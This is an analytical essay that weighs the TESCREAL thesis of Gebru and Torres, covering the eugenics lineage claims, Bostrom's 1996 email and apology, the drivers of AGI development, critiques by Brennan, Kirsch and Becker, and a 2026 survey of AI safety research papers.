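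Effective altruism also has origins that don't depend on the idea of the singularity. In a 1972 essay the philosopher Peter Singer argued that someone who would muddy their clothes to save a drowning child should also give money to save a distant one. Two former hedge fund employees started GiveWell in 2007 to find out which charities save the most lives per dollar. In 2009 the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income.

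But Ord had already written a paper with Bostrom. "The Reversal Test" (2006) argued that many objections to making people more intelligent come from a mere preference for the status quo. So effective altruism had links to transhumanism from the start, though its concern for the poor did not come from transhumanism.

Other sceptics doubt that anyone believes the whole bundle. In *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, Sirius asked Torres how many people do. Sirius has moved in transhumanist circles for decades and has always wondered whether people there were serious. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said he had never met a cosmist, although the acronym implies that he is close friends with them.

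Torres has answered some of this criticism. In *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a live Truthdig event with Gebru, Torres said they needed the acronym because they were tired of repeating seven long words, the same reason given in the earlier article. Torres grants that Extropianism is mostly defunct, but keeps it on the list because later movements adopted its values. Torres also accepts that many members reject the most radical views, but replies that the most influential members often champion them.

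Torres weakens this otherwise good defence by using the label inconsistently. The Truthdig article first defines a TESCREAList as someone who endorses most or all of the bundle, and later as anyone linked to more than one of the seven movements. If "most" means at least four of the seven, any two TESCREALists under the first, stricter definition must have a movement in common. Under the looser one, they may have none. For example, one could be a transhumanist who admires Goertzel's cosmism, and the other a longtermist and effective altruist who thinks posthumans are a silly idea. The documented overlap in people fits the looser definition, but only the stricter one supports the claim that TESCREALists share a worldview.

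The scholar Neşe Devenot has since extended the TESCREAL label to financial and technology elites who promote psychedelic drugs as psychiatric treatments.

### Whether the bundle descends from eugenics

Jaiswal's *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025) summarises how Gebru and Torres divide eugenics into two waves. In the first, eugenicists tried to control who had children. The second began when new technologies made it conceivable to alter genes directly, and Gebru and Torres place the bundle in this wave. Julian Huxley is their main link between the two. Like Levin's objection, the division is a partial answer to transhumanists who say they oppose compulsion.

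This premise conflates a historical claim, that transhumanism descends from eugenics, with a classification. Torres has written that transhumanism is itself a form of eugenics, namely liberal eugenics. If so, it would be eugenics even if Max More had never heard of Huxley. The classification therefore does not show descent, and the evidence of descent through Huxley is much weaker than the case for the classification.

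Bostrom's work supports the classification better than Huxley's career does. *Superintelligence* discusses several routes to a greater-than-human mind, including improving human brains. Bostrom dismisses selective breeding as slow and politically difficult, but takes embryo selection seriously, and its aim is similar to Galton's. In 2014 he and Carl Shulman estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos could raise a child's IQ by up to about 11.5 points, if geneticists knew enough about the genes involved. However, the book's warnings about machines don't depend on its discussion of embryo selection, because they concern a different route.

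James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, object that the eugenic account leaves out the left. *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* argues that critics have lumped varied philosophies into one reactionary bundle, supposedly promoted by a cabal of Silicon Valley elites. Hughes and Sennesh think some of these philosophies have flaws, and they want a left-wing futurism that would correct those flaws. They repeated this argument in Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times* (2025). Hughes is not neutral, since he used to run the World Transhumanist Association.

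The ambition to remake humanity certainly has a left-wing history. Bernal and Haldane were Marxists, and in 1970 the feminist Shulamith Firestone argued for artificial wombs so that women would no longer have to bear children. These cases refute the claim that only reactionaries want to remake humanity, but they are much weaker evidence against Gebru and Torres's argument, because eugenics also had left-wing supporters, such as Muller.

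### Bostrom's email and the claim about prejudice

The best-known evidence for the third premise is an email that Bostrom, then a 23-year-old graduate student, sent to the Extropians' list in 1996 during a discussion of offensive ways of speaking. He wrote that he believed black people were less intelligent than white people, and that most people would take such a remark for hatred, which he illustrated with a racial slur. Torres came across the message in 2022 and described the discovery in Truthdig's *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*. Vice's *Prominent AI Philosopher and ‘Father’ of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email* reported the email alongside Bostrom's later passage on "dysgenic" pressures.

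Bostrom repudiated the message in *Apology for an Old Email*, dated 9 January 2023, saying it did not represent his views "then or now" and calling the slur repulsive. He wrote that unequal access to education, food and health care sometimes leads to differences in cognitive capacity, which he called a moral travesty. He left it to others to debate whether genes also contribute to differences between groups. He said he did not support eugenics as people commonly understand the word, but favoured wide parental choice, including some genetic enhancements. After an investigation, Oxford University told him in August 2023 that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere.

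Torres complains that Bostrom apologised for the slur but did not take back the claim about race and intelligence. This is only partly fair. Bostrom rejected the whole email, not just the slur, but he never said that the claim was false, and his apology does not make clear what he thought about it.

The evidence of prejudice extends beyond Bostrom. Torres cites a former effective altruist who reported in Vox that leaders of the movement had tested a scoring system that deducted points from members who had an IQ below 120 or worked on global poverty or climate change. In 2024 The Guardian reported on a conference at a venue that rationalists and effective altruists use, where one attendee called himself a liberal eugenicist and some speakers had racist connections.

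These cases show that some people in the network hold or tolerate ugly views. Gebru and Torres also need to show that those views came from eugenics through the bundle. Racism and snobbery about intelligence are so common that a young man in the 1990s could have picked them up almost anywhere. A fair test would compare these communities with similar ones, such as programmers of the same age and education who had no interest in the singularity. If both groups were equally prejudiced, the bundle would not explain the prejudice.

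Gebru's own best-known research shows how discrimination can arise without any such ideology. In 2018 she and Joy Buolamwini tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. The programs were wrong about darker-skinned women up to 34.7 per cent of the time, and about lighter-skinned men at most 0.8 per cent, probably because the companies had developed them mainly on pictures of lighter-skinned people.

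Gebru and Torres also charge that builders of AGI use the language of safety and of benefiting humanity to avoid answering for the harm they do now. As an example of this attitude, Silva cites Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. When an interviewer asked him about dangers such as biometric surveillance, he replied that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". That is true, but it is no reason to neglect the other issues while people are alive, and a company could easily use the argument as an excuse. Still, Tegmark was ranking dangers, and someone can rank them badly without thinking any group of people inferior.

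### What drives the effort to build AGI

To support the fourth premise, Gebru and Torres can point to funding and terminology. People in the network helped fund DeepMind and inspire OpenAI. Jaan Tallinn also led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, and Sam Bankman-Fried's companies invested about $500 million in it the following year. Torres credits Goertzel with naming AGI, which Goertzel has written about as a step towards leaving biology behind. Torres does not claim that ideas were the only cause, and says Microsoft and Google naturally expect AI to make money for their shareholders.

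In 2026 the philosopher Seth Lazar called the TESCREAL account "highly polemical" and said that it ignores many other strands in the history of AI. Torres replied that being polemical is "in the eye of the beholder", which answers Lazar's comment on tone but not his more serious objection about history.

AI's founders wanted general machine intelligence long before the Extropians existed. In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and two colleagues proposed the Dartmouth College summer workshop that gave the field its name, conjecturing that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence. Herbert Simon, another founder, predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man could do within twenty years. Anyone who attributes the present interest in AGI to the TESCREAL bundle has to explain why these men had the same goal without it.

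A defender could reply that by the 1990s most researchers had given up on the goal and worked mainly on narrow problems such as speech recognition. Singularitarians and transhumanists kept talking about it, and some of them later founded or funded companies to pursue it. This is a plausible account of how the present effort started, but a much worse one of why it continues. The companies now have paying customers and rivals, so the effort would go on even if those movements lost their influence.

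Both sides agree that many people working on AI do not hold these beliefs. Brennan says that many of them have never heard of any of the seven ideologies. Globaia, whose popular introduction to the argument, *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, is more sympathetic to Gebru and Torres, also says in its notes on their paper that many do not know how close they are to these ideologies. The premise is therefore about founders and funders, and evidence about them does not show what their thousands of employees want.

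Gebru and Torres also make an argument against building AGI that does not depend on history. In their abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprints in part, they argue that engineers cannot properly test an undefined system for safety. A program that looks for tumours in X-rays has a defined purpose, so its makers can count the tumours it misses. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as autonomous systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work". Nobody could list all the situations such a system would meet, let alone test it in each one.

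Developers can still test a general system for particular dangers, such as whether it helps people make weapons. But these tests would cover only the dangers they had thought of, so the argument remains strong.

### Accelerationists and doomers as two factions

Brennan concedes a good deal on the fifth premise, arguing that Yudkowsky and Andreessen can disagree with each other only because they agree about so much else. Both think that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI will do much to shape it, and that intelligences descended from humanity can and should spread to the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would strike a medieval peasant as agreeing on a great deal, such as choosing rulers by vote and allowing people to criticise them.

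Torres goes further and, in a remark quoted by DAIR, calls effective altruists' and effective accelerationists' visions of the future "more or less identical". The comparison with American politics shows why this can mislead. Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections, but few voters would say that it makes no difference who wins. Yudkowsky and Andreessen both want humanity to spread to the stars, but they disagree about whether AI will kill everyone first, and most people would care more about that disagreement.

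Brennan points out that Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Torres therefore sides with Yudkowsky against Andreessen on the most urgent practical question, while rejecting the utopia that the two men share. People's views about what to do now do not depend very closely on their hopes for the distant future.

Torres's opponents say that the real dispute is about facts. According to Brennan, longtermists spend more on AI than on climate change because they think AI is more likely to cause extinction. Ord puts the chance that climate change will cause extinction at about one in a thousand. A longtermist who thought climate change was more dangerous than AI could campaign against air travel. But Torres can reply that people do not form such estimates in isolation, and that a community that has dreamed of superintelligence for thirty years may overestimate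 how powerful and dangerous superintelligence would be.

Hughes and Sennesh compare Torres's argument to a conspiracy theory. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because conspiracy theorists usually allege a secret plan, while Torres relies on books, donations and public mailing lists. Torres also describes having taken part in the movement for about a decade. But conspiracy theorists also tend to fit every contrary fact into their theory. Torres classes both people who want to speed up AGI development and people who want to stop it as TESCREALists, and people who want a six-month pause as moderate TESCREALists. If every position on AGI confirms the theory, those positions are not evidence for it.

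Restricting the premise to people with documented links to the network would make it testable. It would then be largely true of Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the people who learned about AI from them, but it would no longer cover outsiders such as Hinton.

### The charge of genetic fallacy

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog objects that none of this history bears on whether AI is dangerous. Whether the objection holds depends on how a critic uses the history. When Gebru and Torres say that eugenics left prejudices behind in the AGI movement, they are making a causal claim, which may be false but is not fallacious.

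Other critics do commit the fallacy. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023), which maps the disputes between AI ethics researchers and alignment researchers, reports that some ethics researchers regard all worries about alignment as rooted in eugenics. Some also think this ancestry undermines the intellectual legitimacy of alignment research.

Critics of the TESCREAL acronym can also trace the origins of Gebru and Torres's ideas. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology* claims that their talk of millenarianism echoes theological arguments of the early and middle twentieth century about determinism and about Christians who expected to build the kingdom of God themselves. On this view, Gebru and Torres criticize a secular religion with arguments that came from religion. Even if this is right, it does not make them wrong about Yudkowsky. Anyone who accepts that should also accept that a historical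 link to eugenics does not make Bostrom wrong.

Brennan sometimes makes a similar mistake. Torres has called for an end to economic growth and perhaps to technological innovation, and Brennan asks what would then happen to premature babies who need ventilators. That is a fair question about Torres's politics, but it is irrelevant to whether the seven movements are related.

### Kirsch and Becker

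*The Revolt Against Humanity* (2023), by the American critic Adam Kirsch, connects hopes and fears about the human future without basing the argument on eugenics. It compares transhumanists with writers Kirsch calls antihumanists, who think that humans have done so much damage that the planet would be better off without them. Patricia MacCormack, for example, argued in *The Ahuman Manifesto* (2020) that people should stop having children. Transhumanists admire the science and industry that antihumanists hate, but Kirsch argues that both groups can contemplate a world without human beings and find it good.

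Kirsch has noticed a real and surprising agreement between the two groups' conclusions, but his argument does not depend on either group having learned from the other. His pessimists also differ from the people called doomers. MacCormack, one of his pessimists, would welcome the gradual end of humanity, while Yudkowsky, a doomer, wants to prevent it. Kirsch's book is most useful for understanding the few people who say they would be content for machines to replace us.

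Adam Becker, a science journalist with a doctorate in astrophysics, covers almost the same people as Torres in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He thinks Kurzweil, Yudkowsky, the longtermists and billionaires such as Jeff Bezos share a belief in salvation through technology. In his view, this belief appeals to them because it reduces every problem to one that technology can solve, suits their businesses and promises an escape from death. He also discusses eugenics and racism in these circles, but much of his argument is based on physics.

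Mars, for instance, has almost no air, too much radiation and poisonous salts in its soil. Becker argues that Earth would still be the better place to live after an asteroid strike like the one that killed the dinosaurs, so a colony on Mars would be a poor safeguard against such a disaster. He also doubts that growth can continue for long, even in space. Humanity now uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, and the Sun gives out about 4 × 10²⁶. If energy use grew by 3 per cent a year, it would pass the Sun's entire output in little more than a thousand years.

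This approach has an advantage over the argument from eugenics. Radiation on Mars counts against the plan itself, whoever thought of it, so the charge of genetic fallacy does not apply. Becker's case is weaker when he doubts that AGI is coming, because each new AI system tests that doubt, while the soil of Mars will stay poisonous. Like Torres, he also explains rich men's beliefs partly by how those beliefs benefit them, which is a guess about motives and little evidence of whether the beliefs are right.

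### The thesis in 2026

The most ambitious use of the argument in 2026 is the November study by Silva and Serena Oduro, who ask whether AI safety research deals with harm to black people. They take their theory from the Jamaican writer Sylvia Wynter, who argued that the modern West treats the white middle-class man as if he represented all of humanity. Silva and Oduro suggest that AI safety researchers do the same when they decide whose suffering counts as a catastrophe.

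They tested this on 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025, using a language model to classify them from their titles and abstracts. They also said in advance which results would count against their claim. Safety papers rose from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of the total, overtaking papers on AI ethics. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 8 mentioned race and none named black communities. About 11 per cent mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 per cent of the ethics papers.

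Part of this result follows from the definitions, since Silva and Oduro disclose that they told the model to class social bias in language models as ethics in most cases. To avoid this problem, they also recorded how the 254 papers in either field that focused on race described the harm. Only 3 used the language of safety, which supports their claim that the two fields keep racial harm and safety apart.

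Silva and Oduro's figures do not show why safety papers rarely mention race. Papers on machine learning are mostly about algorithms, and many never mention people. Silva and Oduro coded race only in the safety and ethics papers, so it is unclear whether safety papers mention it less often than the other 61,000 or so papers do. If both groups mention it equally rarely, the explanation is probably the habits of computer science.

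One of their findings does not fit the TESCREAL thesis well. Only 28 of the safety papers were mainly about controlling AI systems, AI deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risks. Nearly three-quarters were about how models work internally, how to attack them, or how to train them to behave as intended. Much of the writing about catastrophe appears on forums and in company reports, not at these conferences. Even so, the figures suggest that many people who publish on safety are doing fairly ordinary technical work.

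Silva and Oduro cite Gebru and Torres's 2024 paper for the history and treat its conclusion as established. They infer that the neglect of black people is "not an accident" but a result of the movement's roots. They offer no new letters, reading lists or memberships that would connect safety researchers with eugenicists, so a reader who doubted the lineage in 2024 has no more reason to accept it now.

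Their best evidence does not depend on the lineage. Several of the papers they found show that filters meant to remove toxic language work badly for speakers of African American English. Developers built those filters to make AI systems safer, and the researchers who identified the problem published their work as ethics research.
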